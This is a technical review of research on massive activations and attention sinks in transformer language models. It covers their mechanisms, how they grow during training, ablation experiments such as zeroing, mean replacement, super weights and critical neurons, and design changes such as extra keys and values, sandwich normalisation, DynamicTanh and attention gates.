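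The attention a head gives the spike token can vary, even if the values in that token are constant. If a head gives it 90% of its attention when processing one token and 30% when processing another, the share left for ordinary tokens rises from 10% to 70%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compare this to a gate that opens and closes depending on the input. Removing the massive activations could therefore disable this gate in many heads and affect reasoning, even if the activations themselves hold no information about the problem.

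### One direction, one channel or one layer

The assumption that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged fails in most models. Mao and colleagues compared the vectors before and after SiLU at the first token of random sequences in six models. In Llama 2 7B, their cosine similarity was 0.97, and the output was 81% as long as the input. In QwQ 32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the similarity was only 0.30, and the output was 12% as long as the input. They judged that only Llama 2 7B came close to meeting the assumption.

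They trace massive activations to a single channel in the input of the step-up block, which they call the massive activation gating channel. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is channel 894. For one random sequence, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the others. No other channel at the first token reached a magnitude of 2.

To test whether this channel was enough to trigger the effect, they gave the block random vectors not derived from text. The output had massive activations when they moved the largest entry to channel 894, but not when they moved it to channel 0 or 1742. The size of the entry also mattered. The largest output rose from about 40 to about 400 as they drew the inputs from distributions with more extreme values.

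They also explain why the output still grows with the square of the input. If $x$ is the value in the gating channel, then for large $x$ the output is approximately

$$x^2 \sum_j \alpha_j\, \boldsymbol{\omega}_j$$

where $\boldsymbol{\omega}_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$ scaled to length 1, and the coefficients $\alpha_j$ depend only on the weights. As $x$ grows, SiLU shuts off the columns whose gate input becomes very negative and passes the positive gate inputs almost unchanged. SiLU can therefore alter the vector as a whole a great deal without preventing quadratic growth. For channel 894, a single column accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients, and the large entries of that column are in the channels that develop massive activations. In the other five models, two or three similar columns share this role.

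The single channel looks like a special case of the single direction. If $\mathbf{s}$ points along one channel, then $\mathbf{s}\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ is the value $x$ in that channel, and $\lambda(\mathbf{s}\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}})^2$ becomes $\lambda x^2$. By this formula, a value of 8.8 gives an output about 73 times as large as a value of 1.03 does, which is what Mao and colleagues recorded in that channel at one of the ordinary tokens. Mao and colleagues' account is more specific about the input and rests on more realistic assumptions about SiLU, but it does not explain why training selects one channel rather than another.

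Shi and colleagues trace massive activations to a single layer, which they call the massive emergence layer, and attribute part of the effect to the learned scale in RMSNorm. In layer 7 of Qwen3 4B, the first token's hidden state is concentrated in channels with large scale factors. After rescaling, its vector is much longer than those of the other tokens, and the feed-forward block then amplifies it. When they removed this rescaling step, the large values remained throughout the network but were much smaller. When they removed the feed-forward block, large values still appeared in the middle layers but faded in the deeper ones. The feed-forward block therefore matters most for producing large values that persist into the deeper layers, although other blocks can produce temporary ones.

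Studies do not always agree on which layer produces massive activations. Shi and colleagues place the emergence layer at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 7 in Meta's instruction-tuned version. Mao and colleagues find it in the second layer of a model that DeepSeek built from Llama 3.1 8B. Mao and colleagues look for the first layer whose feed-forward output contains a value that is above 100 and more than ten times the median, whereas Shi and colleagues look for a sudden jump in the size of the hidden state. DeepSeek's further training may also have changed the model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues find step-up blocks in two consecutive layers of Qwen2.5 7B, so even a sudden rise can span more than one layer.

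### Whether sinks depend on massive activations

If massive activations produce attention sinks as described above, preventing them in a trained model should weaken the sinks. Mao and colleagues tested this by changing only channel 894 of the first token in ten sentences and measuring attention in the next layer. At the channel's original value of about 8.8, the first token received 89% of the attention, averaged over all tokens and heads. When they set the channel to −7.5 or lower, the first token's share fell to about 46%.

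The fall is larger than it seems, because the average includes the attention that the first token gives itself, which is always 100%. In a ten-token sentence, the first token would receive 29% on average even if every token spread its attention evenly.

However, the share stayed near 89% for every value down to about −2.5. Ordinary tokens have values near zero in this channel and do not become spike tokens, so setting the first token's value to zero should have weakened the sink if the channel alone controlled it. Either other features of the first token still triggered massive activations, or the sink survived without them. Mao and colleagues show the activations only at settings of 25, where they are present, and −25, where they are absent, so the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

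In Qwen3 4B, Shi and colleagues saw an attention sink in layer 7, although that layer's attention runs before the feed-forward block that adds the massive activations. They attribute the sink to a direction that is already present in the first token's hidden state and that the feed-forward block then amplifies. Massive activations may therefore strengthen and stabilise a sink that has already begun to form.

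*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) argues that sinks and massive activations both limit mixing, the copying of information between tokens through attention. Sinks take most of the attention that ordinary tokens would otherwise give each other. The sink token's own content could then spread to the whole text, but massive activations prevent this because almost none of that content remains after rescaling.

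The same study tested the idea by suppressing the massive activations completely and then removing the sink token's value vector, so that attending to the token added nothing. The sink returned, which suggests that a sink needs only some way to keep the sink token's content from spreading, whether or not massive activations provide it.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Queipo-de-Llano et al., 2026) proposes that models mix information broadly in the early layers, do most of their middle-layer computation with little mixing, and then refine selected information near the end. Massive activations in Llama 2 7B appear, persist and disappear roughly in line with these stages, but this does not show that the activations create them.

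### Growth during training

Massive activations are absent when training starts. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tracked them in nine Pythia models, using ten texts and at least 37 saved versions of each model. They measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median at each layer. In most middle layers, this ratio rose quickly at first, then more slowly, and was still rising when training ended after 143,000 steps. In the first few and last few layers, it typically peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then fell.

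They described both patterns with one curve:

$$f(t) = A e^{-\beta x}\log x + K, \qquad x = \gamma t + t_0$$

Here $t$ is the training step. The logarithm produces the slow rise, and the exponential term can turn it into a decline. Across 188 layers, the curve accounted for an average of 98.4% of the variation over time. But it has five adjustable parameters per layer, and a good fit does not explain why the values grow. The ratio can also fall because the median rises, even if the largest activation does not shrink.

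Chen and Yao offer a reason for the growth that reverses the usual order of cause and effect. Training adjusts a model using gradients, which measure how the prediction error would change if some number in the model changed slightly. For the value vector $\mathbf{v}_s$ of a sink token, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{v}_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_t a_{ts}\,\mathbf{g}_t$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error, $a_{ts}$ is the attention that token $t$ gives to the sink and $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient at token $t$'s output. If hundreds of tokens attend strongly to the sink, their gradients add up there. RMSNorm reduces the gradients that pass back through it, roughly in proportion to the size of the hidden state. A first token with the two massive activations from Llama 2 7B would receive about 240 times less gradient through this step than one whose entries all had a magnitude of 0.2.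 Chen and Yao propose that massive activations grow because they dampen the gradients that sinks concentrate on one token.

They tested this on Llama-type models with about 0.1 and 0.3 billion weights. Their modification, V-scale, multiplies each value vector by

$$\frac{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2 + C}$$

where $C$ is a positive number that the model can adjust during training. This leaves long value vectors almost unchanged and shrinks short ones, including those of sink tokens, along with their gradients. Models trained this way kept their attention sinks, but the first token's hidden state was much less enlarged.

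The result fits their explanation but can also be explained another way. V-scale reduces the sink's contribution to the attention output, so massive activations might no longer be needed to keep the sink's content from spreading. This would agree with the experiment in which removing the sink's value vector restored the sink.

Strong sinks and large activations also do not always increase together with longer training. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens and another on 200 billion. With more training, the share of heads with a sink rose from 46.0% to 63.3%, but the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848. If stronger sinks always required more damping, the activation should have grown. However, the gradients may have become smaller, and the experiment did not measure them.

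*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* attributes the growth to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. This is hard to reconcile with another comparison by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, in which turning weight decay off raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275. The share of heads with a sink fell to 33.8%, and perplexity rose from 10.1 to 10.4, meaning the model predicted text slightly less well. In that model at least, weight decay kept the activations smaller.

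## Zeroing the largest activations compared with zeroing ordinary ones

Massive activations give the spike tokens nearly constant keys, and many attention heads rely on those keys, so removing the activations should disturb every later layer. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B and 13B. They ran each text through the model up to the layer where massive activations first appear (layer 2 in the 7B model, layer 4 in the 13B), replaced the massive activations with chosen values, and ran the remaining layers as usual.

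After each change, they measured perplexity on WikiText, web pages from C4 and books from PG-19. They also averaged accuracy over five multiple-choice tests: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical tasks), WinoGrande (choosing which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence), and ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science questions).

| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Five tests |
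|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B | Set to their mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| Llama 2 13B | Set to their mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

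As a control, they zeroed the same number of activations with average magnitudes close to the median. Performance did not drop.

Zeroing both of the 13B model's massive activations reduced the probability it typically gave to the correct next word of a Wikipedia article from about one in five to one in 5,700. The infinite values for the 7B model must come from rounding or overflow, because a softmax gives every token a probability above zero. They indicate severe damage but don't measure its extent.

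Across the five tests, both damaged models averaged no better than the 40% expected from guessing. A model can score slightly below 40% if it keeps choosing one answer and that answer is less often correct. Sun, Chen and colleagues published only the average, but it suggests that neither model kept much skill on any of the tests. A model that still scored 80% on PIQA and guessed on the other four would average 46%. The damage therefore seems to extend to reading, common sense and science questions alike, with no sign that it was limited to reasoning.

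Fahradyan and colleagues made the same comparison in three much smaller networks, one of which classifies images.

| Network | Number zeroed | Intact accuracy | Largest zeroed | Random ones zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT trained on Shakespeare | 4 | 63.48% | 25.98% | 63.67% |
| Pythia 160M | 6 | 41.21% | 21.09% | 40.55% |
| ViT Tiny (images) | 4 | 71.88% | 59.38% | 71.72% |

The damage was clear but less complete than in Llama 2. The predictions also became fragile. Under an attack that slightly disturbed the input, the small GPT kept 59.38% of its predictions unchanged when intact, but only 1.95% after its four largest activations were zeroed.

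### What the next block receives

Zeroing two activations can do so much damage because RMSNorm rescales the whole vector. In Llama 2 7B, a spike token can have two entries of magnitude 2,622 and 1,547 among its 4,096 channels. If every other channel holds 0.2, zeroing the two large entries cuts the vector's length from about 3,044 to 12.8. Ignoring the learned scale, each ordinary entry then reaches the next block as 1.0 instead of 0.004, about 240 times as large.

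Zeroing the two entries leaves the length of RMSNorm's output at 64 but makes the output almost perpendicular to what it was before. The cosine similarity between the old and new outputs is 12.8/3,044, or 0.004, where 1 would mean the same direction. The next block therefore receives an almost entirely different input for this token. In training, the first token reached that block with its large values in almost every text, so the block had little chance to learn how to handle the new input.

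The change then spreads through attention. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the large values from arising in Llama 3 8B by deleting the output of the first layer's feed-forward block only at the first token. No attention sink formed in any later layer. The hidden states also stayed more varied. An entropy measure of how widely they spread over different directions remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits, whereas in the intact model it fell to 0.02.

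Deleting the block's whole output for that token is less selective than zeroing two channels, because it also removes thousands of ordinary values. It may not be enough in models such as Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, which develop massive activations in more than one stage.

### Equal numbers but unequal disturbances

In Llama 2, zeroing four large activations ruins the model, while zeroing four ordinary ones does nothing. Owen and colleagues zeroed the large activations in other models and found that some still work. These results don't show that the large activations hold what the model uses to reason, or that the ordinary ones are dispensable.

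The control matches only the number of activations zeroed. In the example above, the two large entries account for 99.998% of the vector's squared length, and two ordinary ones account for about 0.000001%. Zeroing the large pair moves the hidden state about 11,000 times as far as zeroing the ordinary pair. If the ordinary pair comes from an ordinary token instead, RMSNorm does not shrink it, but zeroing the large pair still changes the next block's input about 64 times as much.

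Zeroing a larger number of ordinary activations would not remove as much squared length as zeroing the large pair. Matching the pair would take about 230 million activations of size 0.2, but a text of 4,096 tokens has fewer than 17 million activations per layer.

The control also provides little evidence about whether ordinary activations matter, because it removed only a handful out of millions and the rest could easily make up for the loss. Measuring what the small activations contribute requires removing large numbers of them.

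### What the mean values add

Replacing the massive activations with their averages tests more directly whether they hold information. Sun, Chen and colleagues calculated the averages from 100 RedPajama sequences and then tested the models on other texts. Perplexity changed by at most 0.02 and accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. If the exact size of a massive activation had given later layers information about the text, using the average would have removed that information and the models would have predicted less well.

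Zero is also a much more unusual value for a massive activation than for an ordinary one. The largest activation in Llama 2 7B varies so little that zero is 18 standard deviations from its mean, and in Llama 2 13B the figure is 88. At the position that Sun, Chen and colleagues chose to represent the median in the 7B model, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so zero is less than one standard deviation from the mean.

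Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, distinguish two ways an ablation can lower performance: it can remove information about the text, and it can give later layers inputs unlike those in training. They tested several replacement values on entries inside attention heads. Replacing a random half of these entries in Mistral 7B lowered next-token accuracy from 60.05% to 48.03% with zeros and to 49.71% with means. The results are close because most of these entries are centred on zero, so replacing them with their means is nearly the same as zeroing them.

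The two methods can give different results when the mean activation is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy lost under each method when the units most involved in grammar are ablated. The correlation between the two losses was at least 0.988 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are near zero, and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often differ clearly from zero.

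Zeroing and mean ablation give extremely different results for massive activations. Replacing these activations with their mean removes any information in their variation but does almost no harm, so nearly all the harm from zeroing must come from giving later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on. This is evidence that the values act as constants rather than carrying information for reasoning.

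Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their average values at the same tokens, so this did not remove any information in the choice of tokens. In Llama 2 7B, for example, these tokens include the first full stop, whose position depends on the text. The tests also did not require the models to write long solutions, in which small errors can accumulate, although a perplexity change of 0.02 makes a large undetected drop in performance unlikely.

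### Fairer controls

Studies of other parts of language models have used controls that match more than the number of items removed. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) does this for features that an auxiliary network finds in hidden states. It compares the effect of removing a target set of features with that of removing a random set, which is enlarged until its combined contribution to the hidden state is a vector about as long as the target set's.

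In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), removing 26 features linked to self-correction lowered a model's self-correction rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features matched for how often and how strongly they were active raised it to 4.2%, a change within the margin of error. Because of the matching, this is better evidence that the 26 features have a specific role than a comparison with weak or rarely active features would be.

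Zeroing any number of ordinary activations changes the first token's hidden state less than zeroing its two massive ones, but adding a random vector of length 3,044 would change it by the same amount. Spread over 4,096 channels, that vector would change each entry by about 48, which is large compared with the ordinary values but small compared with the massive ones. If the model still worked after this change but not after the zeroing, the harm would depend on which channels changed and not just on the size of the change.

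Other controls can separate the effect of the channel from the effect of the token. In Llama 2 7B, zeroing channels 1415 and 2533 at ordinary tokens would show whether those channels matter even where their values are small. Zeroing a few ordinary channels at the first token would show whether that token is sensitive to any change.

Reducing the large values gradually would also help. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) recommends graded noise for a similar reason, since zeroing activations tends to cause sudden failure, so it gives no smooth curve relating dose to damage. The next table shows what RMSNorm would return for the example vector if an experimenter shrank both large entries by the same factor.

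| Size kept | Output in largest channel | Output in second channel | Output in each ordinary channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55.1 | 32.5 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 55.1 | 32.5 | 0.008 |
| 30% | 55.1 | 32.5 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 50.8 | 30.0 | 0.39 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Even at 1% of their original size, the two entries dominate the next block's input. If the model needs only this pattern, it should still work after very large reductions and fail only when the entries are close to zero. Capping the entries would be a slightly different test, because a cap of 1,000 would make them equal, whereas one is normally 1.7 times the other. This would change the spike token's key as well as its scale.

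### Removing the weight behind the activation

Researchers can also remove massive activations by changing the weights that produce them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that changing a single weight was often enough. In Llama 7B, this "super weight" is an entry of $W_{\text{down}}$ in an early feed-forward block, and setting it to zero reduced the massive activation by 75%.

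Most of the models examined have no more than three super weights, but Phi-3-mini has six. Their locations closely match those of the massive activations. The super weight writes to channel 2533 in Llama 2 7B, channel 4743 in Llama 2 13B and channel 2070 in Mistral 7B, and all three channels have massive activations.

The control in the super weight study kept the super weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than the super weight. This was much harsher than zeroing a few median activations.

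| Change to Llama 7B | WikiText perplexity | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 70.11% |
| Super weight removed | 1,211.11 | 35.14% |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 6.08 | 69.22% |
| Super weight removed, massive activation restored | 720.57 | 50.09% |

The size of a weight therefore does not determine how much damage its removal does. Yu and colleagues slightly overstate the damage when they describe the model as reduced to guessing. Guessing would average about 29% on these seven tests, and the damaged model still scored 39.60% on ARC-Easy and 59.90% on PIQA. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage rather than choose from a list, accuracy fell from 73.51% to 0.52%.

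The last row of the table shows the result of a test of whether the super weight matters only because it creates the massive activation. Restoring the activation recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The weight also acts on every other token, so the remaining damage is unsurprising.

The true recovery may be smaller than 42%. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the published scores after restoration match the intact model's to two decimal places, which is odd for a model with a perplexity of 721. Those scores could be errors in the table. On the other five tests, the recovery was about 31%.

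Yu and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with and without the super weight. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigns "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 passages, removing the super weight from Llama 7B roughly doubled the probability of "the" and raised that of a comma about tenfold. The damaged model favors common tokens that fit almost anywhere, so it fails at ordinary prediction even when no reasoning is needed.

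In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal in five models. Perplexity rose to at least 3,543 in all of them, but multiple-choice accuracy did not always collapse. In OLMo 7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, while accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model can give all four answers tiny probabilities and still rank the correct one highest. The removal may also have been partial, because they zeroed two weights, while Yu and colleagues list four for a version of this model.

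Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights they could find in the relevant matrices of five other models, and this had no effect. They conclude that large size is not enough to identify a super weight. However, they did not search these models for weights that produce activation spikes, so the models may still have super weights.

A model that depends on a super weight may also be able to work without it after a small amount of further training. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting a super weight from OLMo 1B and then training a small patch to one row of the weight matrix. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance without relearning the deleted weight.

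### Neurons selected by the damage they cause

Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the smallest set of neurons whose removal cripples a model. A neuron here is one output channel of a component, such as a feed-forward block, and masking it sets that output to zero at every token. Their search has two stages:

1. Add random noise to the embeddings of a 30-token Wikipedia passage 100 times, and rank all neurons by how much their outputs change on average.
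2. Mask the top neuron, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, until perplexity on the passage is ten times its original value.

In 15 of 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights, masking ten or fewer neurons was enough to sharply raise perplexity. Masking three neurons in Gemma 7B raised its WikiText perplexity from 9.98 to about $6 \times 10^{21}$. In Qwen2.5 32B, it took 45 neurons, and perplexity rose only from 7.40 to 101. Most of the neurons were outputs of $W_{\text{down}}$ in the first or last layers, which is consistent with the work on super weights.

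The search continues until it has done enough damage, so the method partly guarantees that the chosen neurons are damaging, but not that the sets are small or that the damage extends to other texts. Zeroing the same neurons also disabled related models. For example, zeroing seven neurons that Qin and colleagues found in Llama 3.3 70B raised the perplexity of the original Llama 3 70B from 4.35 to 33 million.

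Subramanian and colleagues had zeroed the largest weights in some of these same models without effect. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, masking four neurons raised perplexity from 17.74 to about 1.6 million, so models of this kind do have points of failure, even though ranking weights by size does not identify them.

The search ranks neurons by their sensitivity to noise, so it does not show that large activations are special. When Qin and colleagues ranked neurons by activation magnitude instead, masking as many as 1,000 in three models with about 70 billion weights raised perplexity only modestly. This does not contradict the results for Llama 2, because Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations at the layer where they appear, while a ranking across all components may include many large outputs that the model can do without.

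Qin and colleagues also found that perplexity stayed almost normal as they masked neurons one after another, then jumped. They infer that the neurons work together as a circuit. But their curves are cumulative, so a jump at the third neuron could also mean that only the third matters. Masking every subset of the three would distinguish these explanations.

After masking, three models with about 70 billion weights scored zero on all seven benchmarks, including graduate-level science and mathematics. Guessing would have scored about 25% on the science test, which offers four answers. We can't infer much about reasoning from the zeros, because they arise from a rule that a response counts only if it passes checks on format and coherence. The masked Llama model responded even to "What is 2+2?" with a string of slashes.

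Qin and colleagues scored two of the benchmarks without checking whether the solutions were correct. For HumanEval, a programming test, they counted responses from which they could extract code, whether or not the code worked. For MGSM, a mathematics test, they counted responses containing signs of reasoning, such as arithmetic symbols and the word "therefore". A score of zero on these measures means the model no longer writes anything resembling code or a solution.

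In their most informative experiment for this question, they multiply the outputs of the critical neurons by different factors instead of only zeroing them, and measure perplexity on WikiText.

| Factor | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,295.62 | 12.50 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194.29 | 11,939.63 |
| 0 | 3,850,229.56 | 21,947.56 |
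| −1 | 25.81 | 126.33 |
| −5 | 189.28 | 401.31 |

Halving the outputs does little harm. Reversing their sign changes each output by twice as much as zeroing it but does far less harm, so the size of the change alone cannot explain the collapse.

RMSNorm may explain this if these neurons produce massive activations. Reversing the sign of a massive activation barely changes the length of the hidden state, so the ordinary entries stay as small as before after normalization, whereas zeroing it lets them grow. But rescaling cannot fully explain the damage, because a massive activation at 30% of its normal size should still dominate the next block's input, as in the worked example, yet both models collapse at that factor. Qin and colleagues did not check whether the neurons they masked produce massive activations, so the damage could also come from outputs with a different role, particularly in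 the last layers.

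## Models that work without massive activations

Llama 2 collapses when its massive activations are set to zero, which shows that some trained models need them. Researchers have zeroed these activations in many more models to test whether every trained model needs them. They have also trained models with altered designs to test whether a capable model has to develop massive activations at all.

### Zeroing the values in 17 models

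Owen and colleagues repeated the zeroing experiment in 17 models with massive activations and measured perplexity. Each text began with the model's special start marker. The table gives their results on WikiText.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
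| Gemma 3 1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| OLMo 7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | about $3 \times 10^{24}$ |

In the first eight models, perplexity rose by about 11% at most. It rose by a factor of 10 to 25 in the next three, and the last six collapsed. The Phi-2 result is weak evidence because a perplexity of 64 is poor for an intact model of its size. The test used 4,096-token texts, twice the length Phi-2 was built for.

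Neither size nor design predicts which models still work without massive activations. Gemma 3 does at 1 and 12 billion weights but not at 4 billion. Of the five models whose feed-forward blocks have no gate (GPT-2, Phi-2, OPT and the two Falcons), only Falcon 7B gets much worse, but four models with gated blocks also keep working. Owen and colleagues noticed that the damage tends to be worse when the activations rise suddenly, stay level and then fall suddenly across the layers, as in Llama 2 7B. Gemma 7B is an exception, because its activations peak in the last layer and its performance still collapses without them.

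Some of the models that kept working after their massive activations were zeroed may be less robust than they look. Owen and colleagues zeroed the values only once, and later layers may have rebuilt them in models where they grow in steps, such as Falcon 2 11B. Showing that such a model works without massive activations would require zeroing them after every layer, or at least checking that they had not returned.

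Replacing the values with their averages changed WikiText perplexity by no more than 0.02 in any of the 17 models. The averages were a less exact substitute when Owen and colleagues left out the start marker. In Gemma 3 4B, using them then raised perplexity from 8.47 to 9.00.

Leaving out the marker also prevents massive activations in Gemma 2 9B, and its perplexity rises to 122.60. Zeroing the massive activations directly raises perplexity only to 7.09, so most of the harm from leaving out the marker must come from something other than their loss.

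### Giving attention its own constant

If a model grows massive activations to obtain a constant key, supplying one directly should make them unnecessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They gave every attention head an extra key $\mathbf{k}'$ and an extra value $\mathbf{v}'$, which the model learns in training and then uses unchanged for every text. The output for token $t$ becomes

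$$\alpha'_t\,\mathbf{v}' + \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

where $\alpha'_t$ is the attention weight on the extra key, and all the weights together still sum to one. A head with nothing relevant to attend to can now put its attention on $\mathbf{k}'$, so the model has no need to turn the first token into a sink.

The paper compares a standard GPT-2 with two variants, one trained with a learned token placed before every text and one trained with extra keys and values. All three scored 3.04 on held-out text. The paper calls this perplexity, but for a model this small it is more likely the average log loss, which would correspond to a perplexity of about 21. Massive activations disappeared only in the version with the extra keys and values. Most of its attention went to them, even in the first layer.

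Three simpler changes failed to remove the massive activations: fixing $\mathbf{k}'$ and $\mathbf{v}'$ at zero, adding a learned coordinate to the queries and keys, and adding a constant vector to each head's output. The first failure is surprising, because an extra key with a score of zero and a value vector of zero already lets a head attend to nothing. It may have failed because the head can't adjust that score, so to attend to nothing it has to push every other score well below zero. With a learned key, each query can raise or lower the extra key's score directly.

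The method has not worked well in other models. When Owen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 50 billion tokens, the extra keys and values again shrank the massive activations, but throughout training the model did worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. In a Llama-type model with one billion weights, the largest activation did not shrink at all. The attention heads attended to the extra key in layers 3 to 6, then to the start marker again in later layers.

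### Changing the normalisation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked at a larger scale, training Llama-type models with seven billion weights on 100 billion tokens each and changing one part of the design at a time. The table shows their results for both normalisation and attention gates, which the next part explains.

| Design | Largest activation | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
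| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Same, but normalising queries and keys instead of the block's input | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Gate for each channel | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Gate for each head | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 316 | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| Fixed gate for each head | 1,884 | 41.3% | 10.1 |

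The first change, called sandwich normalisation, rescales what a block adds as well as what it reads:

$$\mathbf{h}_{i+1} = \mathbf{h}_i + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}_i))\big)$$

With 4,096 channels, and leaving aside the learned scale, RMSNorm now limits each entry of a block's output to a magnitude of 64. In Llama 2 7B, a single block adds 2,600 to a channel. Here, at least 41 blocks would have to push the channel in the same direction to add that much.

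However, sandwich normalisation limits the activations only if the learned scale stays moderate. Gemma 3 models also normalise after each block, yet they have some of the largest activations on record. Owen and colleagues mention an investigation that traced these extreme values to the normalisation at the output.

The second variant keeps the output normalisation but normalises the queries and keys after the head computes them, instead of rescaling the hidden state before it enters the head. A huge entry then no longer makes the token a nearly constant input to the head, so training favours such entries less.

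DynamicTanh removes the same benefit by applying $\tanh(\alpha x)$ to each entry separately, where $\alpha$ is learned. With $\alpha = 1$, an entry of 2,600 becomes 1 and an entry of 0.2 stays at about 0.2, whereas RMSNorm would shrink the small entry to almost nothing. The model with DynamicTanh still developed more attention sinks than the standard model, so it must mark the first token by some other means.

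Attention sinks can also become less common while the largest activation grows. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a standard model only on predictions at positions from 1,024 to 4,096, the share of heads with a sink fell to 13.0% while the largest activation rose to 38,470. Perplexity stayed at 10.1.

Only the model with a maximum of 92 is certain to have no massive activations. The other models' maximums still exceed 100, so whether they have massive activations depends on their medians, which the comparison doesn't report. Still, the maximum fell from 3,818 to 153 without worsening perplexity, which suggests that text prediction doesn't need activations in the thousands.

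Owen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their one-billion-parameter model, which they trained on 100 billion tokens. They measured accuracy on seven tests of common sense, factual recall and school science. One of their changes, target variance rescaling (TVR), keeps the spread of the weights near a chosen value during training.

| Design | Largest activation | Median | Average of seven tests | ARC-Challenge |
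|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% | 33.9% |
| Extra keys and values | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% | 32.3% |
| DynamicTanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% | 33.0% |
| TVR | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% | 36.1% |
| Extra keys and values, with TVR | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% | 36.3% |
| DynamicTanh with TVR | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% | 34.8% |

The two DynamicTanh models have no massive activations by any definition and score within half a point of the standard model. The gain with TVR may not come from the smaller activations, since controlling the weights could improve training in other ways. Owen and colleagues class ARC-Challenge as multi-step reasoning, but guessing would score about 25% on it, so a model that scores 34% has little reasoning ability to lose.

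### Letting a head switch itself off

A gate gives a head a direct way to add nothing. In the version that *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the model computes one number per head from the current token's normalised hidden state $\mathbf{x}$:

$$g_h(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{x} W_h^g)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps the gate between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies the head's output by the gate. When the gate is 0.02, the head contributes almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. The head no longer needs a sink with a small value vector to keep its contribution small.

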